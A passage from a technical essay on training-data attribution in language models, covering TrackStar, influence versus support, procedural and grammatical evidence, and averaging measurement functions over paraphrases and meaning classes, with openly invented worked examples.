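Document B only resembles the output. It affected how the model phrases the fact but not which year it chose, so whether it has influence depends on f. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which gives an idea of where word-for-word matches tend to occur. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The last figure is low partly because a decision is presumably only a few tokens long. Even so, someone who wants to know why the model judged an act to be wrong would learn almost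 nothing from the matches in the decision.

### TrackStar: influence without support at scale

Like the county survey, more than half of the most influential documents in the largest test of its kind did not contain the fact. Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of English web text. They divided the text into 365 million passages and used TrackStar to search all of them for the same 5,415 facts as in the Wikipedia search. A typical query is "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with "USA" as the answer.

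TrackStar prepares each passage in advance so that the gradient never has to be computed again:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few erratic parameters don't dominate.
3. Compress the result at random to 65,536 numbers.
4. Apply an approximate inverse Hessian.
5. Scale the list of numbers to length 1.

The score is the dot product of a passage's list with the query's. The index for the whole corpus takes up 87 terabytes.

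In the fourth step, Chang and colleagues try to remove the effect of wording by estimating the Hessian partly from the training passages and partly from the queries. This shrinks the directions that many queries share, such as those associated with the template "is located in the following country". In the smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, the change raised the share of queries with a supporting sentence in the top ten from 41% to 50%, but the effect on the probability of the answer barely changed, from 0.87% to 0.90%. The correction therefore helped much more with finding supporting sentences than with finding influential ones. It also requires a batch of queries with a common template, which a single generated paragraph doesn't have.

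The full corpus had no labels showing which passages state which facts, so a second language model classified each retrieved passage by whether it entailed the answer. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not entail the fact, while 11% of the passages it rejected did entail it.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Supporting passage in top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one training step |
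|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

As in the Wikipedia search, BM25 is better at finding support and TrackStar at finding influence. In the Wikipedia search, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, less than TrackStar's top ten, many of which did not state it. BM25's weaker results on influence are therefore probably not just due to picking poor examples of supporting text.

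The passages that had influence without support were of several kinds:

- *General expectations.* For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, "named after Robert Gerlaw". It has the right relation and the wrong place.
- *Partial matches.* For the place where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was a biography of a political scientist whose first name is also Alemayehu. A model that has learned little about the man himself can still guess an Ethiopian city from his name.
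- *A step in an inference.* For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Dutch is a reasonable conclusion from that.
- *Noise.* For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and games.

For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names involved. Across all queries, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. The share of supporting passages fell for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned many of these facts early in training, so the finished model's gradients for them are small. If so, these facts are like the guidebook example on a larger scale.

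Support and influence aligned more closely as models improved. TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher for the 8-billion-parameter model than for models with 1 billion and 154 million parameters, and higher late in training than early on. Larger models' higher accuracy on the questions probably doesn't explain this, because within the largest model TrackStar did slightly better on the facts that the model got wrong. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models learn facts more from text that states them. Their 8-billion-parameter model answered only 32.4% of the original fact questions correctly. Current models are far more capable, so the gap between support and influence should be narrower in them if the trend continues.

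### Learning a method from documents that lack the answer

When a model solves a problem, the document with the answer may not be the most interesting one to find. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line between two points. It then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's full response, including its working.

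The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which had been asked about more obscure facts. Some of those documents were in Spanish or Portuguese. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. These low figures weren't simply due to answers missing from the sample, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions Ruis and colleagues found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of a reasoning step.

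Text showing how to do the calculation did rank highly. At least one document with the procedure, in code or as a formula, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) for any two points. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on others, but most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

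The JavaScript function doesn't give the slope of any particular line, so it supports nothing by the standard used for facts. But if the content being traced is the method, the function clearly supports it. Influence and support no longer seem to conflict once someone specifies which content they want to trace.

The string measurement makes this finding a little less secure, because responses to similar problems also share phrases and layout. Ruis and colleagues tested for this with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They still attribute part of the correlation to the formatting of the steps. They also searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, so documents with a particular answer might have ranked highly in the rest. They consider this unlikely for sums as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and that seems right.

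*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of experiment. It trained models on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text, code or mathematics, and this improved the later training. Such data state no facts about the world, so what the models gained must have been closer to a method than to a fact.

### Removing indirect evidence for grammar

Neither TrackStar's evaluation nor the main experiment by Ruis and colleagues retrained a model without the documents in question. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 points of English grammar. Training 270 models was practical because each was small, with 67 million parameters.

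The measurement function f depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the ungrammatical "…noticed herself". Everything before the last word is identical in both, so the log-probabilities of those words cancel, and shared phrasing up to that point has no effect on f.

Dai and colleagues ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on this preference. They used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contain the construction itself, which are direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest as indirect evidence. One of these, for a rule about reflexive pronouns after a subject with a relative clause, was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has the pronoun and a subject for it to agree with, but no relative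 clause.

Removing the 60,000 sentences and retraining lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than removing a random 60,000 of matching length and word frequency. This held for all 15 points of grammar in all five starting models. The additional loss was between 3.2 and 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. Removing the indirect evidence for one construction lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that construction and only 0.3 points on the others.

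This is much stronger evidence than a tail-patch test provides that documents can matter without containing the thing learned. But it is about groups of sentences, and a single sentence about ESPN may have had no measurable effect. The largest losses were generally on constructions the models had barely learned to begin with. The rules for identifying direct evidence may also have missed some examples, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

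For five constructions, there was enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 sentences of it, and this too did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is less fair than it looks because the indirect sentences were the most influential ones, while the direct sentences were chosen at random.

The grammar study has an advantage over fact tracing because linguists have a theory of what an influential sentence might have contributed. In 11 of the 15 cases, Dai and colleagues could count how many of the construction's structural features each sentence had. In all 11, the indirect evidence had more of these features than random sentences did, at a median of 4.7 times the rate. When the top result for Cadillac is a podcast advertisement, there is no comparable theory for telling a real but obscure influence from an error in the estimate.

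### Whether attribution methods find the same relation

The twelve-method comparison by Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between families of methods, which suggests that influence, support and resemblance don't usually pick out the same documents and that the distinctions between them matter in practice. The families use different information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Every method scored 1,000 documents for each model on each of five tasks (general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing), and the pattern of agreement changed little between models.

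Schoenegger and Roth also checked 60 pairs of results by hand. BM25 often matched documents because of repeated instructions in the prompts, such as a request to adopt a persona. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped documents whose answers had a similar structure. Some groupings mixed unrelated subjects, such as refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which are alike in that neither solves a task.

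The study doesn't justify assigning each family of methods to one of the four relations. It had no known sources to compare against, so a disagreement between methods may only mean that one of them is wrong. Even within the gradient family, rankings of all the documents with and without a Hessian correction were almost uncorrelated, though both methods are supposed to estimate influence.

### From paraphrases to sources

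The case for replacing the string measurement with a measurement of content rests on an argument in three steps:

1. An idea is what all faithful paraphrases of a text have in common.
2. A suitable measurement responds only to what they have in common.
3. So a document that moves the measurement is a source of the idea.

Premise 1 works well for the Harrow sentence and less well elsewhere. Names cause the mildest problem. Every faithful paraphrase of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" contains "Zorald Pfaff", so by this definition the name is part of the idea. Even a perfect measurement of content would therefore depend on some exact strings, and a document that merely repeats the name might change the result.

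A pun's content depends on its exact wording. "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" needs two readings of "flies like", and no paraphrase keeps both, so the exact string is the right thing to attribute. The same is true of much poetry and many slogans.

Definitions are hard to paraphrase because they are partly about words. Even if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same thing, replacing the first with the second turns "A bachelor is an unmarried man" into "An unmarried man is an unmarried man", which no longer defines anything. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the word being defined but can reword the explanation.

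One general rule for settling such cases is the requirement from Worledge and colleagues that a paraphrase be true under the same conditions as the original, but this is too permissive for mathematics. "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21" are both true under all conditions, so each would count as a paraphrase of the other. Premise 1 is best understood as a convention in which someone decides, before measuring anything, which changes preserve the idea. This decision is easy for a plain fact but takes most of the effort when the idea is a theme.

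Under Premise 2, the measurement should stay the same when the wording changes but the content does not, and it should change when the content does, even if the wording hardly differs. Both requirements are necessary, since a function that always returned the same number would meet the first. Experiments are needed to determine whether any real measurement meets both, and the answer may differ between measurements.

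Even if a measurement ignores wording, the document it ranks highest may not be the source of the idea. In one of TrackStar's results, the measurement function covered only the answer, "Addis Ababa", so there was hardly any phrasing for a document to match. The top passage was still about a different Alemayehu from the one in the prompt. Ignoring wording wouldn't remove that passage, because the passage makes Addis Ababa a likelier answer however the answer is phrased.

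Measuring an idea against its closest rivals, much as the grammar study measured one sentence against another, would filter out documents that only make the whole group more likely. Suppose a model gives each year from 1930 to 1939 a probability of 0.08 as the opening date of the Harrow Bridge, which leaves 0.20 for all other years. A document about a bridge-building programme in the 1930s raises each of the ten to 0.09. Document A raises 1932, the correct year, to 0.40 and lowers the other nine to 0.05. Both documents make 1932 more likely, so a measurement of its probability alone would pick up both. But the ratio of 1932 to 1934 stays at 1 after the first document and rises to 8 after Document A.

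Suppose one document states that the Harrow Bridge opened in the same year as the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and another gives the Sydney date as 1932. A model that can combine them will favour 1932 over every other year for the Harrow Bridge's opening. Neither document states that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932, and the second doesn't mention Harrow. It seems reasonable to call them joint sources, but a test that checks each document separately for support would reject both.

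The argument establishes that a document that changes a good measurement of content helped cause the model to express the idea. To be a source of the idea, the document must also contain the idea or an identifiable part of it. Worledge and colleagues suggest a similar double test for memorisation, in which a document must match the output exactly and also have high influence. Replacing the exact match with paraphrase or entailment gives a workable definition for ideas. Under this definition, the local history of Harrow is a source, but the guidebook, the county survey and Document B are not. The JavaScript function also counts as a source of the method for finding slopes. The definition does not identify who said something first, which would also require publication dates.

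The double test works only if someone can name the idea. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to select fine-tuning examples that made models more or less misaligned, and retraining confirmed that the selection worked. But the paper reports no convincing explanation of what the influential examples had in common. Influence correlated somewhat with scores for how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting examples by those scores worked less well. Although the influential examples clearly changed the models, nobody can yet say what idea, if any, the models learned from them.

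## Averaging the measurement over paraphrases

Combining the probabilities of several paraphrases of the model's sentence can make the measurement depend less on wording. The table lists five wordings of the Harrow sentence. Document A states the fact, while Document B only shares the original's wording. The original's probability comes from the earlier calculation, and the other numbers are invented.

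| Wording | Probability | Share of the total | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. | 0.011 | 73% | 1 | 3 |
| Cars have used the Harrow Bridge since 1932. | 0.002 | 13% | 1 | 0 |
| Drivers first crossed the Harrow Bridge in 1932. | 0.001 | 7% | 1 | 0 |
| In 1932, vehicles began to cross the Harrow Bridge. | 0.0005 | 3% | 1 | 0 |
| Since 1932, cars have been able to cross the Harrow Bridge. | 0.0005 | 3% | 1 | 0 |

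On the original wording alone, B ranks first by 3 to 1.

### Two ways to combine the probabilities

Call the probabilities of the m wordings p₁ to p_m. One option is to average their logarithms:

**f_mean = (log p₁ + … + log p_m) / m**

The other is to add up the probabilities and then take the logarithm:

**f_sum = log(p₁ + … + p_m)**

The influence score multiplies ∇f by terms that don't depend on f. Since the gradient of f_mean is the average of the gradients for each wording, a document's influence on f_mean is the average of its influences on those wordings. Document A scores 1 and Document B scores 3/5 = 0.6, so A now ranks first.

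For f_sum, the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, and the slope of p_i is p_i times the slope of log p_i. This gives:

**∇f_sum = w₁∇log p₁ + … + w_m∇log p_m, where w_i = p_i / (p₁ + … + p_m)**

The weights are the shares in the table's third column. Document B therefore scores 0.73 × 3 = 2.2 and Document A still scores 1, so B stays first. A would overtake B only if the original's share fell below a third, which would require the four paraphrases together to be more than twice as probable as the original. That is unlikely with a handful of paraphrases, because the model wrote the original and so probably gives it a relatively high probability.

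The imbalance gets worse with length. Suppose a paraphrase of a 100-token passage is only slightly harder to predict, with a log-probability 0.1 lower per token. The total difference is 10, which makes the original about 22,000 times as probable as the paraphrase. For a passage of that length, f_sum is practically the same as the string measurement.

f_sum does have a natural meaning, since it is the log-probability that the model writes one of the listed wordings. (Summing over every wording the model might produce is a separate approach.) f_mean is stranger as a description of the model, because a sentence that the model would almost never write counts as much as one it writes often. But that equal weighting is what allows the effects of wording to cancel.

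### Why the wording can cancel

Averaging works in the example because B's high score depends on one wording. Each score is the sum of a content part, which is the same for every paraphrase, and a wording part, which changes between paraphrases. Document A has a content part of 1 and no wording part. Document B has no content part and a wording part of 3 on the original only, so its average over m wordings, including the original, is 3/m. B still ranks first with two wordings, ties with A with three, and ranks below A with four or more.

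In practice, the wording parts will not be exactly zero on the other paraphrases. If they vary around zero with a typical size of σ and are uncorrelated, their average has a typical size of σ/√m. Five paraphrases reduce it to 45% of σ, and twenty reduce it to 22%. If each pair of wording parts has correlation ρ, the average has a typical size of σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With a correlation of 0.25, five paraphrases reduce it to 63% of σ and twenty to 54%. No number of paraphrases can bring it below 50% at that correlation, so a few very different paraphrases work better than many similar ones.

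The calculation also assumes that A scores equally well on every wording, which is less likely to be true. When Grosse and colleagues reworded their invented training sentences and kept the query fixed, a sentence kept its influence only if it gave the information in the same order as the query. Document A mentions Harrow and then 1932, but the last two wordings in the table put the year first. If A scored 0 on those two, its average would fall to 0.6, the same as B's.

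In a large corpus, each paraphrase also has its own distractors. "Cars have used the Selwick Bridge since 1957" would score highly on the second wording for the same reason that B scores highly on the first. Its average would be as low as B's, so averaging still helps. But a document that matched one wording strongly enough, with a score above 5 in this example, would still outrank A.

### What every paraphrase keeps

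Every faithful paraphrase of the Harrow sentence contains "Harrow" and "1932". If a page gains influence just by mentioning Harrow, it gains that influence on all five wordings, so averaging over them doesn't remove it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give an idea of how common such pages are. They trained one GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that name was very common. For the facts that only the first model learned, they ranked training sentences by influence, using a simpler method related to EK-FAC. Of the top ten sentences, 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned just one.

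The benchmark in that study has three wordings of each fact, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". All three contain both names, so averaging over them would probably do little about the sentences that mention only one. Comparing the fact with a wrong answer doesn't solve this either. Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct statement minus their influence on the same statement with a wrong answer, and for facts the two rankings were fairly similar. A sentence that mentions only France can still favour "Paris is in France" over "Paris is in Germany".

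Paraphrases from a single language model may share more than names. If the model tends to use formal vocabulary, all five paraphrases will be formal, and any formally written document will score higher on all of them. Using several models or asking for different styles should reduce the correlation, but more varied paraphrases may be less accurate. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), a study of how attackers can recover personal data from language models, tried two models for paraphrasing German text. The second scored about 90% on an automatic measure of shared meaning, compared with 61–70% for the first. Its paraphrases also shared more words with the originals.

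Layout can matter too. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* presented questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and structured data, and compared the gradients of the answers in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in different types of format had a similarity of about zero. If this carries over to ordinary text, averaging over five paraphrases of a bulleted list that all keep the bullets will still favour training documents with bulleted lists.

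The finding may not carry over fully to paraphrases, because the study measured only the answer, and "True" and "B" have less in common than two paraphrases of a sentence. But a similarity of zero would also be a problem for averaging. If a source document matched only the paraphrases in its own format, varying the format would lower its score along with the distractors' scores. The paraphrases have to differ enough that the effects of wording cancel, but stay close enough to the source that it scores well on most of them. The right amount of variation probably depends on the model, since larger models share more between different wordings.

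### Large gradients and altered claims

f_mean gives every wording the same weight, but the gradients themselves differ in length. As shown earlier, each token contributes to the gradient with a weight of 1 − p, so an awkward paraphrase full of improbable words can have a very large gradient. Eight tokens with a probability of 0.9 have a total weight of 0.8, while eight with a probability of 0.1 have a total weight of 7.2. The sentence that the model is least likely to write could therefore dominate the average. f_sum largely avoids this because an improbable paraphrase gets a small weight.

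The usual remedy is to scale each paraphrase's gradient to length 1, which must be done before averaging. With a single query, scaling multiplies every document's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged, but with several paraphrases it changes how much each one contributes to the average. The result is still the influence on a well-defined measurement function, a weighted sum of the paraphrases' log-probabilities in which those with large gradients get small weights.

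Scaling the documents' gradients, as Dai and colleagues did in their grammar study, is a separate choice, and it can favor very short texts. In the Wikipedia experiment, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. The same could happen with a very short paraphrase in the query, so keeping the paraphrases at similar lengths seems sensible.

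A paraphrase can also change the claim. "The Harrow Bridge was built in 1932" replaces a claim about when the bridge opened with one about when it was built, and the builders might have finished a year before it opened. If this is one of five paraphrases, a fifth of the measurement is about construction. One safeguard is to have a language model check that the original and the paraphrase entail each other. The check has to run in both directions, because "The Harrow Bridge opened in the 1930s" follows from the original but leaves out the exact year.

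Averaging adds little computation if the system stores the documents' gradients, as in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026). Five paraphrases require five query gradients, but the system can average these into one before searching the corpus, so the search takes no more computation than it would for a single string.

### Changing the prompt or the language

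If the model's answer is just "1932", only the question can be paraphrased. The measurement function is then the log-probability of "1932", averaged over several versions of the prompt. A document that makes "1932" more likely only after the words "opened to traffic in" will score high on one version and low on the rest.

For longer answers, a researcher can paraphrase both the prompt and the answer. However, paraphrasing the prompt slightly changes what is being measured. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a strange reply to a particular prompt may be interested in a detail of its wording, such as a leading phrase, and averaging over paraphrases of the prompt could hide that detail's effect.

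Translation is the most extreme kind of paraphrase because it replaces almost everything except names and numbers. Whether it helps depends on the model. In the smallest model that Grosse and colleagues tested, English passages had almost no influence on translated queries. In such a model, a Korean version of the Harrow sentence would give both documents a score near zero, which would lower both averages without changing their order. In a larger model, A might keep the part of its score that comes from content while B lost the part that comes from wording, which would make the translation more useful than another English paraphrase.

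*How do languages influence each other?* (2023) fine-tunes a model on the same examples in several languages and estimates the influence of 10,000 training examples on each test example. It then counts how often translations of the same content appear among the most influential examples. Frequent matches would suggest that the content part persists even when the vocabulary changes completely.

### Finding an original from its paraphrase

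Averaging can help only if a paraphrase's gradient still points towards the source. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *Select or Project?* on a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model whose training data are public. They took 988 prompt-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both the prompts and the answers. For example, "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?", and in one answer a "relatively broad" question became a "quite extensive" inquiry.

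For each paraphrase, the researchers used BM25 to select five candidates from the 988 pairs, always including the original. They then compared the paraphrase's gradient with each candidate's by cosine similarity. A test succeeded if the original was the closest of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They repeated the test with queries that paired the paraphrased prompt with a new answer written by the model.

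| Part of the gradient used | Paraphrased prompt and answer | Paraphrased prompt, model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Best small selection of components | 99.8% | about 36% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

The 99.3% figure shows that a paraphrase by another model can preserve the match between gradients. In some of the few failures, GPT-4o-mini had carried out the prompt instead of rewording it. Asked to paraphrase a request to translate a German sentence, it returned the English translation.

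However, this was an easy test. The answers had a median length of 369 tokens, and a sentence-by-sentence paraphrase of such an answer is likely to keep its order, layout, names and technical terms. The original also had to rank above only four other texts. Even originals that gradient methods ranked only 30th to 40th in the rewriting test by Wang and colleagues would nearly always rank above four texts picked at random. The four texts here were the most similar in wording, which makes the test harder, but in a varied set of 988 examples even the closest matches may be about other subjects.

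The 21.8% is no better than guessing, since the standard error with 988 examples is about 1.3 percentage points. This result matters because people usually apply attribution to text that the model wrote, but it doesn't prove that gradients fail to trace content. A model of this size may have given a different answer from the one in its fine-tuning data, perhaps drawn from pretraining. In that case the original was not the source, and a good method should not have ranked it first. Hinterleitner and colleagues did not check whether the new answers had the same content as the old ones.

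There may also be a mathematical reason for the low score. The average gradient of log p over every answer the model could give to a prompt, weighted by each answer's probability, is exactly zero. This is because p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, and the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The gradient of a randomly sampled answer therefore partly reflects which words the model happened to choose. Averaging over a model's own answers also cancels the content along with the wording, so it is useless unless someone first picks out the answers with the same content.

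Using only some parts of the gradient raised accuracy somewhat, to 36%. Hinterleitner and colleagues split the gradient into 113 parts, one for each weight matrix, and added them one at a time, each time choosing the part that improved accuracy most. The 36% is probably optimistic, since they chose the parts by their accuracy on the same examples. On the model's own answers, the first and last layers did best and the middle layers did worst, whereas Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract matches in the middle layers and more shared tokens at either end. Perhaps the little that the gradients picked up was shared wording.

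Every query in this study was a single text, so the results are not direct evidence about averaging. No published experiment appears to compare a paraphrase-averaged query with a single-string query on the same training data. The case for averaging therefore depends on the cancellation argument and on indirect evidence. A first comparison would be simple to run, since the benchmark that Sindlinger and colleagues used already has three wordings of each fact. Someone could rank the same sentences using one wording and then using the average of all three, and count how many of the top results state the fact in each case.

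### Rewriting the training document instead

A researcher can also keep the query fixed and paraphrase the training document. If Document B becomes "Vehicles first crossed the Selwick Bridge in 1957", it loses the phrase it shared with the query, and its score should fall. Document A should keep most of its score when paraphrased. Each paraphrase requires a new gradient, so this is practical only for a shortlist of top results. The new score estimates the influence of a text that was never in the training data, but it is enough to show whether the original document ranked highly because of its phrasing.

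In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples on a larger scale and retrained the models, but for a different purpose. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their measurement function was the average log-probability per token of 300 abstaining answers to 300 different questions. To vary the wording, a language model wrote each answer in one of eight randomly chosen styles. This function is close to f_mean, except that the answers share a behaviour instead of a single claim.

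Using EK-FAC, they ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence on this function and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. For each group, they retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced the selected answers with abstentions:

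| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in every model. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. This is a serious problem for the influence scores, which are meant to predict the effect of a small change in weight. Averaging over 300 answers did not fix it. Even if averaging gives a better measurement function, the estimate of influence on that function can still be wrong.

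These rewrites change what the example teaches, so they don't separate wording from content. One of the lowest-scoring examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the original answer compared them. The rewritten answer was a generic refusal. Luo and colleagues also found that the rewritten examples had higher influence scores than the originals, which they interpret as a change in the training signal. But the new answers were short statements of uncertainty, much like the 300 answers in the measurement function, so some of the increase could come from shared phrasing.

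The selected examples are more encouraging. Many of them, at both ends of the ranking, involved questions that can't be answered, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The effects of rewriting were also concentrated on the two kinds of unanswerable question that made up most of the 300, those with no known answer and those with a false premise. Averaging over many differently worded answers therefore seems able to find training examples relevant to the behaviour. Without a ranking based on just one of the 300 answers, we can't tell how much the averaging helped.

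To test the effect of wording directly, someone could paraphrase the selected answers instead of replacing them with refusals, then retrain the model and measure the probability of the original output. If that probability barely changed, the examples' influence would have come from their content. If it fell about as far as it does when the examples are deleted, the influence would have come mostly from their phrasing.

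## Measuring the probability of a meaning across the model's own samples

A measurement that averages over a fixed set of paraphrases depends on which paraphrases someone wrote. Another way to reduce the effect of wording is to count everything the model might write with the same meaning, weighting each version by how often the model would write it.

The set of all completions to a prompt that say the same thing is a meaning class, C. The meaning-class probability is the total probability of its members:

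**P(C) = the sum of p(y) over every completion y in C**

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this sum to measure how certain a language model is of an answer. In one example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4. Both answers have the same meaning, so that meaning has probability 0.9, although the model would look undecided if the answers were counted separately. For attribution, the measurement function f can be log P(C).

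Suppose the prompt is "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" and the model has only three ways of giving the right answer. The first wording is far more probable here than in the earlier calculation because the question already names the bridge. The table gives invented probabilities before and after a little extra training on one of two documents. Document B shares the wording but is about the Selwick Bridge, while Document A contains the fact.

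| Answer | Before | After training on B | After training on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932. | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Cars have used the Harrow Bridge since 1932. | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Drivers first crossed the Harrow Bridge in 1932. | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| **Meaning class (total of the three)** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.56** |
| All other answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

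If the model's output was the first wording, the string measurement ranks B above A, with scores of 0.06 and 0.03. Measuring the class probability reverses the ranking, with 0.06 for A and zero for B.

### Where the extra probability comes from

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if training on B makes "opened to traffic in" a more common way to answer, it must make other phrasings less common. The string measurement includes only the increase, whereas P(C) also includes the decreases, even for wordings that nobody listed.

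This cancellation depends on the prompt. After a question about when the Harrow Bridge opened, most alternatives to one phrasing are other phrasings of the same kind of answer. Without a prompt, the extra probability would come mostly from sentences about unrelated subjects, and P(C) would rise along with the probability of the string. This measurement is therefore of little use for free-standing text without a question or some other context.

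The cancellation also requires the model to be equally accurate in every phrasing. Suppose half of its answers use "opened to traffic in" and give the right year 80% of the time, while the other half use "dates from" and give the right year 40% of the time. P(C) is then 0.60. If training on B raises the share of the first phrasing to 60%, P(C) becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. B gets credit for 0.04 although it contains nothing about Harrow. The measurement is correct, since B did make the model more likely to state the fact, but B doesn't support the fact, so a check for support is still necessary.

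### The gradient of a meaning

log P(C) has the same form as f_sum, the logarithm of the paraphrases' total probability, but with the whole class in place of a short list. As before, ∇P(C) is the sum of p(y) · ∇log p(y) over the completions in C, and dividing by P(C) gives:

**∇log P(C) = the sum, over every y in C, of [p(y) / P(C)] · ∇log p(y)**

The fraction p(y) / P(C) is the probability that a sample from the model is y, given that the sample falls in C. The gradient is therefore the average of ∇log p(y) over the samples that fall in C. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for a different purpose, training a model on problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. There, C is the set of correct answers, and a correct answer only has to mean the same as the reference answer.

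A document's influence on log P(C) is the same weighted average of its influences on the individual wordings. In the table, the three wordings have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on B raises the probability of the first by 20% and lowers the others by 27% and 40%, so the weighted changes are +12, −8 and −4 points, which add up to zero. Training on A raises the three probabilities by 10%, 13% and 20%, so the weighted changes are +6, +4 and +2 points, which add up to the 12% rise in P(C) from 0.50 to 0.56.

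Choosing a class is essential because the average of ∇log p(y) over everything the model might write is zero. The average over a limited number of samples won't be exactly zero, so an attribution program would still turn it into a ranked list of documents. The list would look normal, but the ranking would reflect only which completions happened to be sampled.

Since the overall average is zero, the average inside C has to balance the average outside it. Rearranging gives:

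**∇log P(C) = (1 − P(C)) · (average inside C − average outside C)**

This has the same form as the gradient for a single token, with meanings in place of tokens. In a string measurement, the factor 1 − p can give a well-learned fact much less weight than the words around it. Here 1 − P(C) multiplies the whole gradient, so it leaves the ranking of documents unchanged. But it makes the gradient harder to estimate when the model knows the fact well, because the gradient shrinks while the random variation between samples does not.

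### Estimating the gradient from samples

Nobody can list every completion in C, but the formula only requires an average, which sampling can estimate. Drawing N completions from the model, keeping the K that fall in C, and averaging their gradients gives a single query gradient. Searching the training data with it takes no more computation than searching with the gradient of one string.

Sampling also avoids a problem that a fixed list of paraphrases has with long passages. The original may be 22,000 times as probable as any one paraphrase on the list, so it dominates the list's total probability. But the full class of passages with the same meaning may contain billions of paraphrases, and then a new sample from the class will hardly ever be the original.

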